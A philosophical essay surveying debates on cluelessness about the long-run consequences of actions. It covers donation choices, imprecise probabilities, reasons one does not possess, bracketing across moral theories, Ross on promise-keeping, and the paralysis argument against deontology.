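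The essay about a £1,000 anti-malaria donation is more cautious. It objects to requiring the donor to expect that an idealised evaluator would favour her gift. It is unclear whether this evaluator knows everything or has only our evidence and unlimited power to reason about it. Even an evaluator who knew every fact about human happiness, fish pain and insect experience might find no common scale for adding them up. The donor should therefore start with the reasons she has evidence for, rather than with global welfare, and reach an overall verdict only if she can weigh those reasons. Unknown effects may justify less confidence, more caution and further investigation, but their bare possibility doesn't automatically create a reason "equal and opposite" to a benefit she has evidence for.

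The sunrise essay goes further than this one, because it holds that the donor can sometimes conclude that one gift is better.

### What DiGiovanni claims

After the competition for which both essays were written, DiGiovanni listed several ways entrants had misunderstood him. When he wrote that we have no reason to choose one strategy over another on impartial grounds, he meant that the balance of reasons favours neither. He doesn't deny that there are pro tanto reasons to donate, so pointing out that the donation saves a child isn't enough to refute him.

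He also relies on more than bare possibility. He thinks there are positive arguments that the unidentified consequences include very weighty reasons both for and against an action, and that it is ambiguous which side weighs more. These are the arguments about past reversals and unrepresentative samples that the advocate for digital minds had to face. They also apply to consequences we are only coarsely aware of, so the donor would face them even if she ignored everything she had never conceived of.

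DiGiovanni also thinks that we have information about the consequences that trouble him, but that it points in different directions. Several entrants had argued that consequences on which we have no information at all shouldn't affect our decisions, but he isn't talking about those.

DiGiovanni also thinks his standard is less demanding than it sounds, because the donor doesn't have to know what an idealised evaluator would conclude. If, for every x, she has exactly as much reason to think the evaluator would value her gift at −x as at x, she should expect its value to be zero. This answers the objection that she would need to see the whole future, but not the objection that there is no common scale. He allows the idealised value to be imprecise, and if no common scale exists, more evidence about the gift's effects won't make it precise.

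The clarification narrows the dispute considerably, because DiGiovanni agrees with both essays that a bare possibility isn't enough to defeat a reason. They still disagree about whether the evidence for weighty unidentified reasons is good enough to leave the donor without a verdict.

### Can a consideration defeat a reason if its direction is unknown?

A rebutting defeater supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose a reliable colleague tells the donor that an important fact she doesn't know about the charity counts against giving. The donor now has a rebutting defeater, even though she doesn't know what the fact is. But if the colleague says only that the fact is important, that gives her no more reason to keep her money than to give it. An unidentified consideration can therefore rebut a reason, but only if the agent knows whether it counts for or against the action. We don't know whether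 the considerations in DiGiovanni's argument count for or against saving the child, so they can't rebut the reason to save the child.

It is harder to say whether unconceived considerations can undercut a known reason. Chappell argues in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* that they can't. Our ignorance may be a reason to believe that other reasons would far outweigh the reason to save this life if we knew more. But "outweighing is not undermining", so the original reason keeps its force. This is plainly right about the child, because the colleague's message doesn't make the nets less likely to save a life or make that life less valuable.

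However, as in the station case, the message could undercut the donor's inference from this reason to the verdict that giving is better overall. If saving the child is worth 10, giving is better only if everything else doesn't, on balance, count against it by 10 or more, and she may no longer be entitled to assume this.

The comparison with Pollock's red lamps isn't exact, though. Under the lamps, the object's appearance may be no evidence of its colour, whereas saving the child always adds 10 to the total. That gives the verdict some support, and the donor needs to know whether it is enough.

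Chappell thinks the unknown reasons make no difference, since we have no more reason to expect them to count against the action we prefer than for it. A commenter asked whether this means they cancel in expectation or we may leave them out. These are different claims, as the donor found when a small long-run effect counted against the nets. Chappell concedes that the question is harder when we can see a range of considerations but don't know how to weigh them. For example, clearing a forest for factory farms might reduce suffering by reducing the number of insects, but we may not know how likely this is, or whether most insects have bad lives. Chappell says the right expected value is then "a judgment call". DiGiovanni thinks nearly every large-scale choice is like this.

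### Three remainders

How much the unidentified consequences matter depends on what the donor can say about them. Suppose again that saving the child is worth 10.

| What she can say about the unidentified consequences | Their expected value | Total for giving |
|---|---|---|
| They may be huge, but they are as likely to favour giving as keeping the money | 0 | 10 |
| She can't tell which side they favour, but their expected value is small | −5 to 5 | 5 to 15 |
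| She can't tell which side they favour, and their expected value may be large | −50 to 50 | −40 to 60 |

Giving has the higher expected value in the first two cases, and only the last leaves the verdict open. DiGiovanni's argument therefore works only if the unidentified consequences are both huge and ambiguous, because the verdict stands if huge consequences are equally likely to be good or bad, or if ambiguous ones are small.

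The verdict changes when the bottom of the range falls below −10. With a range of −9 to 500, the donor should give. With a range of −12 to 500, under maximality she may keep the money. A stronger known reason would withstand more ambiguity, since a reason of 60 would outweigh even the −50 in the last case. But the donor can't strengthen her position by giving more. Ten times as much money might save ten times as many children, but it would probably also have about ten times the side effects, so a total of −40 to 60 would become −400 to 600, which is no clearer.

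The mere possibility of unidentified consequences is compatible with all three cases, so it can't show that the donor is in the last one. But the sunrise essay has a similar problem, because the donor's failure to find a reason against giving doesn't show that the missing reasons are small. To reach a verdict, she needs some evidence about the size or symmetry of what she hasn't found, as we have when we predict the sunrise.

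### What the record of sunrises tests

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace took history to cover 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 sunrises. After n successes and no failures, his rule of succession gives

probability of another success = (n + 1) / (n + 2),

so the odds on tomorrow's sunrise are 1,826,214 to 1. Laplace thought they were far better still for someone who understood why the sun rises.

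Processes that nobody has conceived of could also have acted on any of those mornings, and in well over a million of them none stopped the sunrise. The record is therefore evidence about unconceived processes as well as known ones, which is why we can ignore the unconceived ones here.

The claim that nets save children has a record like the sunrise's, though a smaller one. Researchers have compared deaths among children with and without nets, and anything unforeseen that made nets less effective would have affected the results. But the analogy doesn't extend to the claim that giving a net is better overall, which has no record because nobody has observed the total consequences of giving one. If n is 0, Laplace's rule gives a probability of one half, but only because it treats every possible success rate as equally likely beforehand, which is the principle of indifference again.

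The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford has an argument that might seem to cast doubt even on whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if they have thought of all the serious ones. Stanford argues that they have repeatedly missed some. Darwin, for instance, supposed that particles from all over a parent's body collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. On Stanford's account, he never considered that parent and child might be alike because both develop from the same inherited material. Since earlier scientists overlooked alternatives that the evidence supported equally well, today's scientists have probably overlooked some too.

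When Einstein proposed an alternative to Newton's theory of gravity that Newton had never conceived of, people changed their account of gravity but still expected the sun to rise. Stanford accepts that we can use a theory to make predictions without believing that it is true, because the predictions have their own track record. The donor has no such record for her verdict about the total effect of a gift. That verdict depends entirely on her account of how the gift's effects spread through the world, and Stanford's argument gives her some reason to doubt that account.

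But his argument is weaker when applied to actions than to theories. If an unconceived rival theory is true, the accepted theory is false. The child still survives, though, if giving also has an unconceived consequence, which may be another reason to give.

The donor might still say that she knows giving is better, even if she can't find the flaw in DiGiovanni's argument. Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, holds that knowledge can survive an argument one can't fault. People who watch a rabbit come out of an empty hat know that it didn't appear from nowhere, even if they can't explain the trick. Fantl thinks an apparently flawless argument is least able to defeat knowledge when we would expect to be fooled by it, for example because it uses statistical methods we aren't trained to assess. Many donors are in that position with arguments about imprecise probabilities. However, the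 belief must already amount to knowledge. The donor has strong independent support for believing that nets save children, but very little for any belief about their total effects.

### Where the verdict runs out

Some choices are clear even to someone who worries about total consequences. In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, Buhler (2026) asks how far such cases extend, using a story about a train whose stops are choices, each less certain than the last. Passengers should get off before their preferences become arbitrary. The first choice is easy, assuming that human extinction would be bad, because the passenger only has to not press a button that would certainly cause it.

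At the next stop, a superintelligent AI system is about to try to wipe out humanity, and the passenger can prevent the attempt. The attempt would probably succeed, but if it failed, the survivors might be better at preventing later catastrophes. That possibility is small enough to ignore here. It matters more when the attackers are bioengineers, and still more when they are leaders of nuclear-armed states, because each group is less likely to succeed than the one before. Much later, the train reaches the realistic choice of whether to try to persuade the US government to take nuclear risks more seriously. Trying might divert attention from other risks, or make the government more suspicious of Russia and readier to retaliate.

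In terms of the donor's table, the known reason gets weaker as the cases become more realistic, while the range of unidentified effects grows. One kind of reasoner always stops accepting the verdict well before the first realistic choice, but can't say exactly where the cutoff is. Buhler argues that once we accept a verdict in the easy cases, DiGiovanni has to explain why no real choice is like them. Buhler doesn't claim that any realistic choice falls before the cutoff.

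A commenter objected that the button is an easy case only because its description includes the long-run result. If it merely had a label reading "guaranteed catastrophe", and the label might be wrong, we would have to work out the consequences. Buhler replied that the description of the AI system's attack doesn't include the long-run result, since the attack might fail. The commenter answered that we can reach a verdict on the attack only to the extent that we already have some idea of the long-run expected value. This seems right, and it means that an agent facing a real choice would need both a strong visible reason and some grounds for thinking that the invisible consequences were small or balanced.

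### Reasons the agent does not possess

The donor could instead argue that unidentified consequences don't affect what she ought to do. Lord (2013), in *The Importance of Being Rational*, holds that only the reasons a person possesses determine what they ought to do. A person possesses a reason only if they are in a position to know the relevant fact and are disposed to treat it as a reason.

In one of Lord's cases, Jack lives in New York and his mother is dying in a California hospital. She needs an operation that Jack can't afford, but a visit would comfort her greatly. A pawn shop in Queens is selling a rare Picasso so cheaply that he could buy it, borrow against it and pay for the operation. Jack doesn't know the shop exists. Objectivists have to say that he ought to go to Queens, whereas Lord thinks he ought to go to California.

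Lord supports this by comparing reasons with abilities. Sam, who is 4 feet 11 inches tall, has a chance to win $10 million by spinning through a full circle and dunking a basketball. It would be wonderful if she did, but it isn't true that she ought to, because she can't. Lord argues that reasons can make it true that you ought to do something only if you can act for them, and that you can't act for reasons you don't possess. Jack might wander into Queens by luck, but he couldn't go there because of the Picasso. Fantl agrees that, in one important sense of "should", a decisive reason you are unaware of has no bearing on what you should do.

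The effects the donor has never conceived of are like the Picasso. If they don't count, she has a reason to give and nothing of comparable weight against it. But she may possess evidence that there are reasons she doesn't possess. Lord can't dismiss such evidence, because he says that if a reliable adviser tells you not to go into the next room, you have a reason to stay out even if you don't know what is in there. Similarly, a friend could give Jack a reason to stay in New York by telling him that he could do more for his mother there.

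*A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* argues that testimony can give the donor evidence about total consequences. Suppose a better-informed researcher has studied evidence that the donor can't inspect, and reports that giving has better total consequences. The report is evidence for the donor even though she can't reproduce the analysis. Some unknown fact could undermine her trust in the researcher, but if that possibility alone defeated this evidence, we couldn't rely on any expert. This is a good argument, though a commenter doubted that anyone is an expert on consequences that extend indefinitely. The essay leaves open the empirical question of whether anyone now has adequate grounds for such trust.

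The donor could also deny that evidence of missing reasons counts against giving. Chappell appeals to contrastive reasons, which Hare takes to be things you can say for one option and not for the other. If there are weighty unidentified reasons on both sides, you can say that for both giving and keeping the money. It would then not be a contrastive reason for either, and nothing would oppose the reason to save the child.

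One of Lord's cases suggests an answer. Margaret has to choose one of three envelopes. The third contains $900. Either the first or the second contains $1,000, with equal probability, and the other is empty. Margaret doesn't know where the $1,000 is, so she doesn't possess the reason that its location provides. But Lord says that she possesses a separate reason to take each of the first two envelopes, namely the 0.5 chance that it contains the $1,000.

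The donor may be in a similar position. Her evidence for large hidden benefits from giving is a reason to give, and her evidence for large hidden harms is a reason not to. Each reason favours one option over the other, so each meets Hare's condition. Margaret knows that her two reasons are equally strong, but the donor doesn't know how strong hers are. Lord's theory therefore excludes effects for which she has no evidence, but it doesn't determine the range in which the remaining effects fall.

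### The miners and the third option

Margaret should take the third envelope for the same reason that Jill, the physician, should prescribe drug A. Lord traces such cases to Derek Parfit and Donald Regan. In Parfit's version, rising water has trapped 100 miners together in one of two shafts, and the rescuers don't know which. The rescuers can close one of three floodgates.

| | The miners are in shaft A | The miners are in shaft B |
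|---|---|---|
| Close the first gate | 100 saved | 0 saved |
| Close the second gate | 0 saved | 100 saved |
| Close the third gate | 90 saved | 90 saved |

If each shaft is equally likely, the first two gates save an expected 50 miners each and the third saves 90. The rescuers don't need precise probabilities to see that the third gate is best. Suppose the probability p that the miners are in shaft A could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. The first gate saves 100p miners on average and the second saves 100(1 − p), which is between 30 and 70 in each case. The rescuers can't rank those two gates, but the third is better than both on every probability function. (If p could be anything from 0 to 1, maximality would permit all three, because the first gate saves more than 90 when p is above 0.9.)

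So when weighty unidentified reasons on both sides prevent an agent from ranking two options, they may still favour a third. A donor choosing between two causes could split the money, but this only sometimes works. If half a gift does half as much good, the result of splitting is midway between those of the two full gifts, so it can't be better than both. But suppose a full gift does 100 units of good if the unidentified reasons favour that cause and none otherwise, while half a gift to the favoured cause does 80 because the first few pounds achieve the most. Splitting then does 80 whichever cause they favour, and the donor is in the same position as the rescuers.

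Another candidate is to investigate first. Suppose the unidentified consequences of giving are worth 50 or −50, so that giving is worth 60 or −40 in total, and keeping the money is worth 0. Let p, the probability of the good result, be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. For a cost of 5, the donor can find out which result to expect and then give only if it is good. The expected values are

giving now = 60p − 40(1 − p) = 100p − 40,

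investigating first = 60p − 5.

Giving now is worth between −10 and 30, so maximality doesn't settle whether she should give. Investigating is worth between 13 and 37, so it is better than keeping the money under every probability function. It is also better than giving now, by 35 − 40p, which is between 7 and 23.

*A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* uses the same structure to reject the conclusion that no action is ever better supported than another. A donor who investigates can still give afterwards if that seems best, so once better informed, she will never rank the option she chooses below giving. She can know this now without knowing what she will discover. The argument requires that the investigation not remove any of the options and that its own consequences not be large enough to swamp the comparison.

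Both conditions are hard to meet in practice. A child may die of malaria during the investigation, which removes the option of saving that child. Investigating also has side effects. In a discussion with Vinding, who recommends research and saving resources for later use, DiGiovanni objected that any concrete plan of this kind is likely to have large unintended effects. If the donor's investigation had unidentified consequences worth anything from −50 to 50, its advantage over keeping the money would lie between −37 and 87, and she again couldn't tell which option was better. Vinding replied that large and uncertain side effects need not prevent one option from being better than another in expectation. That is true, but the donor then needs a reason to think the side effects of investigating are smaller or more balanced than those of giving. She might have one if she only spends a week reading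 existing studies, but probably not if she founds a research institute.

### The verdict of the judges

*Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026) offered $7,000 in ordinary prizes, plus up to $50,000 for an original solution to cluelessness or a critique decisive enough to move the debate. Entrants submitted 76 essays. Aldred and Tremlett report that Thornley won the first prize of $2,500 for the argument about tossing a coin. Vinding and Impartial Partially won $1,500 each. The judges did not award the large prize, which remains open.

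Like the miners case, Thornley's argument introduces an option that is better than another on every probability function. Clifton thought that being best on only one function is weak support for an option. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one function but terrible on another, where leaving to campaign for a pause is better.

Mogensen questions whether the principle behind bottom-up bracketing favours option a in the case of the three people. Under option b, either person 2 or person 3 gets 20, depending on an uncertain event. Mogensen suggests calling whichever of them would get it "Twiggy". Twiggy gets 20 from b and nothing from a, so a is certainly worse for Twiggy. If we may count people under such names, everyone's interests are clear, and the principle favours b. The verdict therefore depends on how we individuate people, which the agent may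 also be uncertain about.

Vinding's proposal would let the known reason of 10 make a difference even when the total lies between −40 and 60. The midpoint of that range is 10 and half its width is 50, so giving is better to degree 10/50 = 0.2. If the unidentified consequences lie between −5 and 5, giving is fully better. Crisford (2026), in *A case for ignoring unawareness*, also argues that consequences can give us reasons to prefer an action even if it isn't better on every probability function.

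Mogensen was unsure how to understand these degrees, because maximality concerns whether one option should be preferred to another, which seems to call for a yes or a no. Clifton worried mainly that, in practice, the limits of our probabilities may be so "hopelessly fuzzy" that we can't say whether giving is better even to some degree. Vinding had allowed for vague degrees, and argued in the discussion that a small improvement to one option would still raise its degree slightly, even if the comparison remained unclear.

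Clifton also objected that the rule can change its verdict when we add the same consequences to both options. To compare two options, Vinding subtracts one midpoint from the other and divides by the sum of the two half-widths. An example of his own uses four probability functions and adds a background prospect to both options.

| | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Function 4 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
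| Option A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 to 1 |
| Option B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 to 0 |
| Shared background | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 to 1 |
| A with the background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 to 0 |
| B with the background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 to 1 |

A is better to degree (0 − (−1))/(1 + 1) = 0.5 without the background, and B is better to the same degree with it, although the difference between A and B on each function hasn't changed. Vinding replies that it isn't obvious that we should ignore the background when we compare expectations about total outcomes. But most of what will happen in the world is the same whichever charity the donor chooses, and it would be strange if her choice depended on her estimate of it.

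Clifton prefers to subtract B's value from A's on each function first and then take the midpoint of the differences. Here the differences run from −1 to 1 with or without the background, so the midpoint is 0 and neither option comes out ahead. This rule can rank three options in a circle, but Clifton isn't sure that degrees of preference have to avoid circular rankings.

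## Keeping a promise: reasons that do not depend on the total good

So far, almost every reason has concerned the good an act will do. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, describes a choice in which another kind of reason competes with the total good. You have promised A something that will do him 1,000 units of good, but by breaking the promise you could do 1,001 units of good for B, to whom you have promised nothing. The other consequences are equally good. If the right act is always the one that produces the most good, you ought to break your promise.

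Ross doubts that anyone who reflects on the case will believe that one extra unit of good justifies breaking the promise to A. He thinks only a much larger difference would. His view is the same if the extra unit would go to A himself, because you owe A the particular thing you promised as well as whatever good you can do him. An ordinary person who keeps a promise out of duty is thinking mainly about the past, and usually has no opinion on whether the total consequences will be the best possible.

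Utilitarians reply that the other consequences are never equal, because each broken promise weakens people's trust in promises. Suppose that keeping the promise strengthens this trust by 20 units and breaking it weakens it by 10. Keeping it then produces 1,020 units in total and breaking it 991. Ross answers that we can raise the benefit B gets from the broken promise from 1,001 units to 1,031. Breaking it then produces 1,021 in total, so the utilitarian has to recommend breaking it for a gain of one unit. Ross also imagines two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. Nobody's trust in promises is at stake, but Ross holds that the man who made the promise still ought to keep it.

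A consequentialist could instead count a broken promise as bad in itself. If breaking the promise is worth −20, keeping it is better by 19, so the consequentialist agrees with Ross that it should be kept. The two views are then hard to tell apart when we know the other consequences.

### How indeterminacy spreads

Ross stipulated the totals in his example. Suppose instead that the man at the station has promised his friend the lift but doesn't know which choice will do more good overall. He can know that he made the promise without predicting the consequences. Duties of gratitude and of repairing a wrong also depend on what people have already done. Ross adds the ties between husband and wife, parent and child, and friend and friend, and objects that Moore's theory treats other people only as possible beneficiaries. We might naturally hope that reasons like these can decide the matter when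 the balance of good is indeterminate.

Ross still holds that even when we are under a special obligation, an act's tendency to promote the general good is one of the main factors in whether it is right. Greaves thinks any plausible moral theory will give consequences some weight, so cluelessness is a problem for non-consequentialists too.

Suppose the promise is worth 20, and the effect of the lift on the good of everyone has an expected value somewhere between −50 and 50. Then

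advantage of giving the lift = 20 + (−50 to 50) = −30 to 70.

Under maximality, the man may break his promise. Ross's own test doesn't help him either. If breaking a promise is justified when it would do more than 20 units of extra good, the man can't tell whether breaking this one is justified. If the remainder cancelled in expectation, like the pedestrian's, keeping the promise would come out 20 units ahead.

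He could give the general good less weight. If he multiplies it by k, the lift is better on every probability function only if 20 − 50k is positive, so k must be below 0.4. But if the remainder ran from −50,000 to 50,000, k would have to be below 0.0004. Preventing an accident, if that were worth 10,000, would then count for less than 4, and he would have to keep a trivial appointment rather than prevent the accident. Ross thinks he plainly should miss the appointment. Kant's view that some duties admit no exceptions has the same fault in a more extreme form.

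### Setting aside theories that give no verdict

In *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing*, DiGiovanni (2025) tries to stop cluelessness from spreading without making promises absolute. Kollin and colleagues set aside people whose interests were unclear. DiGiovanni applies the same idea to moral theories, setting aside those that can't rank the options and following the rest.

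The agent first gives each theory a weight, which may represent his confidence that the theory is true or its share in a pluralist view that combines several theories. He then picks a rule for combining theories, such as multiplying each theory's assessment by its weight and adding the results. The rest works like top-down bracketing, with groups of theories in place of groups of people. He should prefer an option if every group that counts favours it.

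Suppose the man's old teacher, to whom he owes a great deal, needs his help at the same hour. The figures below already include the weights.

| | Advantage of giving the lift |
|---|---|
| Keep promises | 20 |
| Repay benefactors | −8 |
| Promote the good of all | −50 to 50 |

The first two theories together favour the lift by 12. Adding the third to either or both of them makes the comparison indeterminate, so he sets the third aside and drives his friend. He still compares the strength of his promise with the strength of his debt. A simpler rule could count each theory as a vote for every option it permits, so that the third counts for both, but that rule ignores how much is at stake for each theory.

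William MacAskill had objected that using some theories to break ties in others goes wrong when there are three options. Suppose the man can drive his friend to the station, drive her only as far as a bus stop, or stay at home. Let p be a probability that could be anything from 0 to 1.

| | Keep promises | Promote the good of all |
|---|---|---|
| Station | 2 | 200p |
| Bus stop | 1 | 200(1 − p) |
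| Home | 0 | 100 + 200p |

The total good doesn't settle whether the station is better than the bus stop, or whether the bus stop is better than home. His promise favors the first option in each comparison by 1. But staying at home does 100 more good than the station whatever p is, so home beats the station by 98 once he subtracts 2 for his promise. The rankings therefore form a circle, with the station above the bus stop, the bus stop above home, and home above the station.

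DiGiovanni starts with the test that Kollin and colleagues use for circular rankings, which rules out none of the three options. The man then adds the margins by which each option wins and subtracts those by which it loses. The station scores 1 − 98 = −97, the bus stop 1 − 1 = 0, and home 98 − 1 = 97. He should therefore stay at home, which is sensible because home beats the station by 98 and the other two margins are only 1 each.

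The method also rules out obviously wrong acts, such as kicking a puppy. Nearly all the theories that give a verdict condemn the kick, and no plausible theory recommends it. This is so even if someone is clueless about its total effects, which could include outrage that inspires an onlooker to do something important.

### What counts as one theory?

Bracketing between theories has a problem with its units, similar to the one for bracketing between people. DiGiovanni's unit is a "normative view", which combines a moral theory with principles for forming beliefs and a rule for making decisions. He argues that this choice is not arbitrary, because a person who is unsure about ethics already asks what each view recommends and then combines the answers. But he accepts that there is no privileged way to separate one view from another.

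In Kuutti Lappalainen's example, an engineer named Elena has found a dangerous flaw in a product. She can leak it to the press, which would have the best consequences, or report it internally, which would be more loyal. At first she divides her moral outlook into two theories. After weighting, a slightly partial form of consequentialism favours the leak by between 27 and 120, and virtue ethics favours the internal report by 28. Together they give the leak an advantage of between −1 and 92, which doesn't settle which option is better. Taken separately, the two theories favour different options, so she may do either.

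Now she splits each theory in two.

| | Advantage of the leak |
|---|---|
| Impartial consequentialism | 30 to 90 |
| Partial consequentialism | −3 to 30 |
| Virtue ethics that puts honesty first | −8 |
| Virtue ethics that puts loyalty first | −20 |

All four together still give a range of −1 to 92. But any three that include impartial consequentialism favour the leak, and every smaller group that gives a verdict is contained in one of these threes. She now has to leak, although her evidence and values have not changed.

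The promise case has the same weakness. If the man treats Ross's pluralism as a single theory that includes both promises and the general good, the lift's value under that theory ranges from −30 to 70, so he should set the whole theory aside, along with his promise. If he treats each of Ross's duties as a separate theory, he sets aside only the general good and keeps the promise. DiGiovanni permits the second description, but Ross thought of fidelity and beneficence as duties that one person has and must weigh against each other, not as rival theories.

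Hedden's objection to bracketing between people also applies here. A theory that can't rank two options might give the man a reason of uncertain strength rather than no reason. DiGiovanni replies that a theory which ranks neither option higher provides no objection to either choice. This is a reasonable answer for someone who is unsure which theory is true, since he can check which choices each theory forbids. It is less convincing for a pluralist, who is already sure that the general good matters and knows that a loss of 50 would outweigh his promise.

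A different worry is that theories with precise but poorly supported estimates will dominate the decision. Suppose the man gives a weight of 0.01 to a theory that relies on best guesses about the distant future, and the best guess is that breaking the promise would do 10,000 units of extra good. That contributes −100 to the case for keeping the promise, which easily outweighs the reason to keep it. DiGiovanni answers that we can't compare the two numbers without asking how good the reasons for each are, and he finds the reasons for precise long-run estimates weak. He admits that favouring the long run is not obviously unreasonable. His answer leaves much to the judgment of the person comparing the theories, and someone with more faith in best guesses would reach the opposite verdict by the same method.

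One commenter asked why moral theories should get special treatment. Someone may know what to do if the effects of his acts fade within a century, but be clueless if they last longer, and he may be unsure which is the case. DiGiovanni's method doesn't let him set aside the possibility that the effects last longer, because that is a claim about the world rather than a moral theory. DiGiovanni agreed that some suspicion of this distinction is fair.

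### The paralysis argument

Ross lists the duty not to injure others separately from beneficence and considers it more binding. We should not in general kill one person to keep another alive. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) argues that this common view makes unidentified consequences a worse problem for its defenders than for consequentialists.

Suppose a sealed box contains a pair of enchanted dice. You gain a dollar if you shake it, but a low roll saves somebody's life and a high roll kills somebody. Anyone who thinks that reasons against harming are stronger than reasons to benefit should leave the box alone, because the chance of saving a life doesn't make up for an equal chance of killing. Driving to the supermarket is much the same, since it changes who is born, and those people will cause some fatal accidents and prevent others.

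The argument needs two asymmetries. Reasons against causing harm must be stronger than reasons against allowing it, and stronger than reasons to provide equal benefits. The second is needed because of a case from Philippa Foot, in which you can reach five drowning people only by driving over someone on a narrow path. Driving on would benefit the five, so the difference between doing and allowing harm doesn't fully explain why driving on is wrong.

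MacAskill and Mogensen argue against restoring the balance by saying that causing a benefit also counts for more than allowing one. In their example, you have the only vial of a drug and can either use it to save one person or let somebody else use it to save five. You should obviously let the other person save the five, so doing the saving yourself doesn't seem to count for more.

Suppose the unforeseeable effects of the man's drive include 1,000 units of expected harm and 1,000 of expected benefit. If he sits still, the same amounts of harm and benefit will occur, but he will only have allowed them. Let the harms he causes count double. Then

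giving the lift = 20 + 1,000 − 2 × 1,000 = −980,

sitting still = 1,000 − 1,000 = 0.

With harms counted double, he should break his promise and sit still. If harms and benefits counted equally, the remote effects would cancel and keeping the promise would come out ahead by 20. But even if harms counted only 3 per cent more than benefits, giving the lift would total 20 + 1,000 − 1,030 = −10.

This problem differs from the earlier ones because the man's evidence is perfectly symmetrical. In the cancelling argument, the size of the remote effects did not change the expected advantage of helping, but here larger effects strengthen the case against doing anything. MacAskill and Mogensen consider this conclusion absurd and offer it as a reason to doubt the asymmetries.

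### Do remote harms count as harms he has done?

MacAskill and Mogensen consider several versions of the common reply that the man hasn't harmed anyone if a stranger's great-grandchild causes an accident. One is that harm doesn't count as yours if it comes about through someone else's free choice. But it seems wrong to sell weapons to a murderous dictator, even if he would otherwise buy them elsewhere. A long and obscure chain of causes can't excuse you either. Suppose a stage magician shows you a button that starts a machine of millions of unknown parts, and tells you that a person in the front row will end up dead if you press it. You would be doing harm by pressing the button.

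Another reply is that we may ignore harms that are too unlikely to foresee. This requires a threshold of probability, and a fixed threshold gives strange results. Suppose the probability that pressing a button would kill one person is just below the threshold. If you then learn that it would kill a million people with the same probability, you should surely reconsider pressing it, yet the fixed threshold still lets you ignore the harm.

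Sitting still might also count as doing something. If an earthquake throws you on top of somebody who will suffocate unless you move, you do more than merely allow the death by lying there. The future that follows if the man sits still also depends on his doing so. MacAskill and Mogensen aren't certain that their argument favours immobility, but they think inactivity normally counts as allowing. If it doesn't, they expect the argument to require something almost as unappealing, such as living without plans or intentions.

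### Narrower constraints on harm

It may be better to accept that the man causes these harms and deny that all of them get extra weight. *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) reports a suggestion by David O'Brien, based on the doctrine of double effect, that the constraint covers only harms that we intend or use as a means to our goals. The man does neither, so his remote harms get no extra weight and cancel against the benefits. The drawback is that the constraint no longer covers Foot's driver, who doesn't need the person on the path to die in order to save the five. The essay suggests that our intuitions about such cases probably reflect mostly how vivid the victim is, which would make them a poor basis for any constraint.

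*Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* questions whether the asymmetry is strong enough. It argues that having a child also causes a great many harms over generations, yet most deontologists who have thought about it believe that having children is permissible. Perhaps the benefits of ordinary life greatly outnumber the harms, but according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the argument, we can't assume this about our everyday actions.

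Even if the unidentified benefits outweighed the harms, giving the lift could still be worse than sitting still. Suppose there will be 3,000 units of benefit and 1,000 of harm whichever he does, but harms he causes count double. Giving the lift is then worth 20 + 3,000 − 2,000 = 1,020, where 20 is the value of the lift itself, and sitting still is worth 3,000 − 1,000 = 2,000. Because the benefits occur either way, they don't offset the extra weight of the harms he causes. Appealing to them could show only that driving is permissible although sitting still is better.

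The same essay gives a more promising example, in which Eric is on his way to rob a bank and you cut him off in traffic, so the robbery happens a few minutes later and in a slightly different way. You caused that particular robbery, in a sense, but you didn't wrong its victims. Similarly, people will have children and drive cars whether or not the man leaves his house. One commenter suggested that we care only about causes that make a kind of event more likely. When people blame carbon emissions for floods in Lisbon, they mean that emissions made such floods more likely, not just that the weather would otherwise have been different.

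*The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023) defends a principle of this kind. If an act doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm, as judged in advance, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. The man has no grounds for thinking that his drive makes any particular future person more likely to suffer. The remote harms therefore count the same whether he goes or stays, and the balance of reasons favors keeping the promise by 20.

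MacAskill and Mogensen had argued against a related idea with a case from Frances Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance that will automatically run over a pedestrian when that is necessary to save a larger number of people on board. The ambulance improves everyone's chance of survival, but MacAskill and Mogensen think buying it would be wrong. This may not refute the 2023 principle, because the ambulance creates a new danger to pedestrians in exchange for its benefits, while the man's drive leaves everyone's chances unchanged. The enchanted dice are harder to explain, because if rolling them is as likely to save each person as to kill them, it raises nobody's overall risk of death, and the principle then seems to remove the special objection to rolling.

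Williamson's *On Cluelessness* (2022) also answers MacAskill and Mogensen's argument by refining the distinction between doing and allowing harm, so that it gives plausible verdicts under risk and uncertainty. This is a good place to resist the argument, because MacAskill and Mogensen take the extra weight given to doing harm from cases where we know who will die, such as Foot's, and multiply it by probabilities in cases where we don't. A defender of the constraint can accept the extra weight in the first kind of case without accepting that it stays the same in the second.

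MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different solution. If an act aims to improve the whole long-run future, its expected benefits may be large enough to outweigh the harms. But then "your every motion must be at the service of posterity", so the man would still have no time for his friend. The essay on altruistic longtermism objects that anything that makes a long future more likely also makes a future of enormous suffering more likely. A project with 300 units of expected benefit and 200 of expected harm would be worth 300 − 400 = −100 if harms counted double. The solution also requires him to know which acts improve the long-run future, and someone with a remainder of −50 to 50 doesn't know that.

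### Is a pluralist better placed?

A pluralist has reasons that a strict consequentialist lacks, and can be sure of some of them without predicting anything. But rejecting consequentialism doesn't solve the problem of cluelessness. Williamson also makes a cluelessness argument against a rival approach, which says we should satisfy people's relevant claims, weighted by strength. And a pluralist who sets no limit on how much the total good can count still has the consequentialist's problem, with one more reason to weigh.

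A narrower duty of beneficence would help the man. He could hold that it requires him to help only when he has good grounds for thinking he would be helping, so an act with unclear total effects neither fulfils nor breaches it. His promise would then decide the matter, but he would still have to miss an appointment to prevent an accident he could foresee. This duty is closer to what most people mean by kindness than a duty to maximise the good of everyone who will ever live. Ross could not easily agree, since he thought in 1930 that an act's rightness depends on its whole nature, including effects nobody can know. Consequentialists can adopt a similar limit by bracketing, but it is harder for them to justify because they think only the total good makes an act right.

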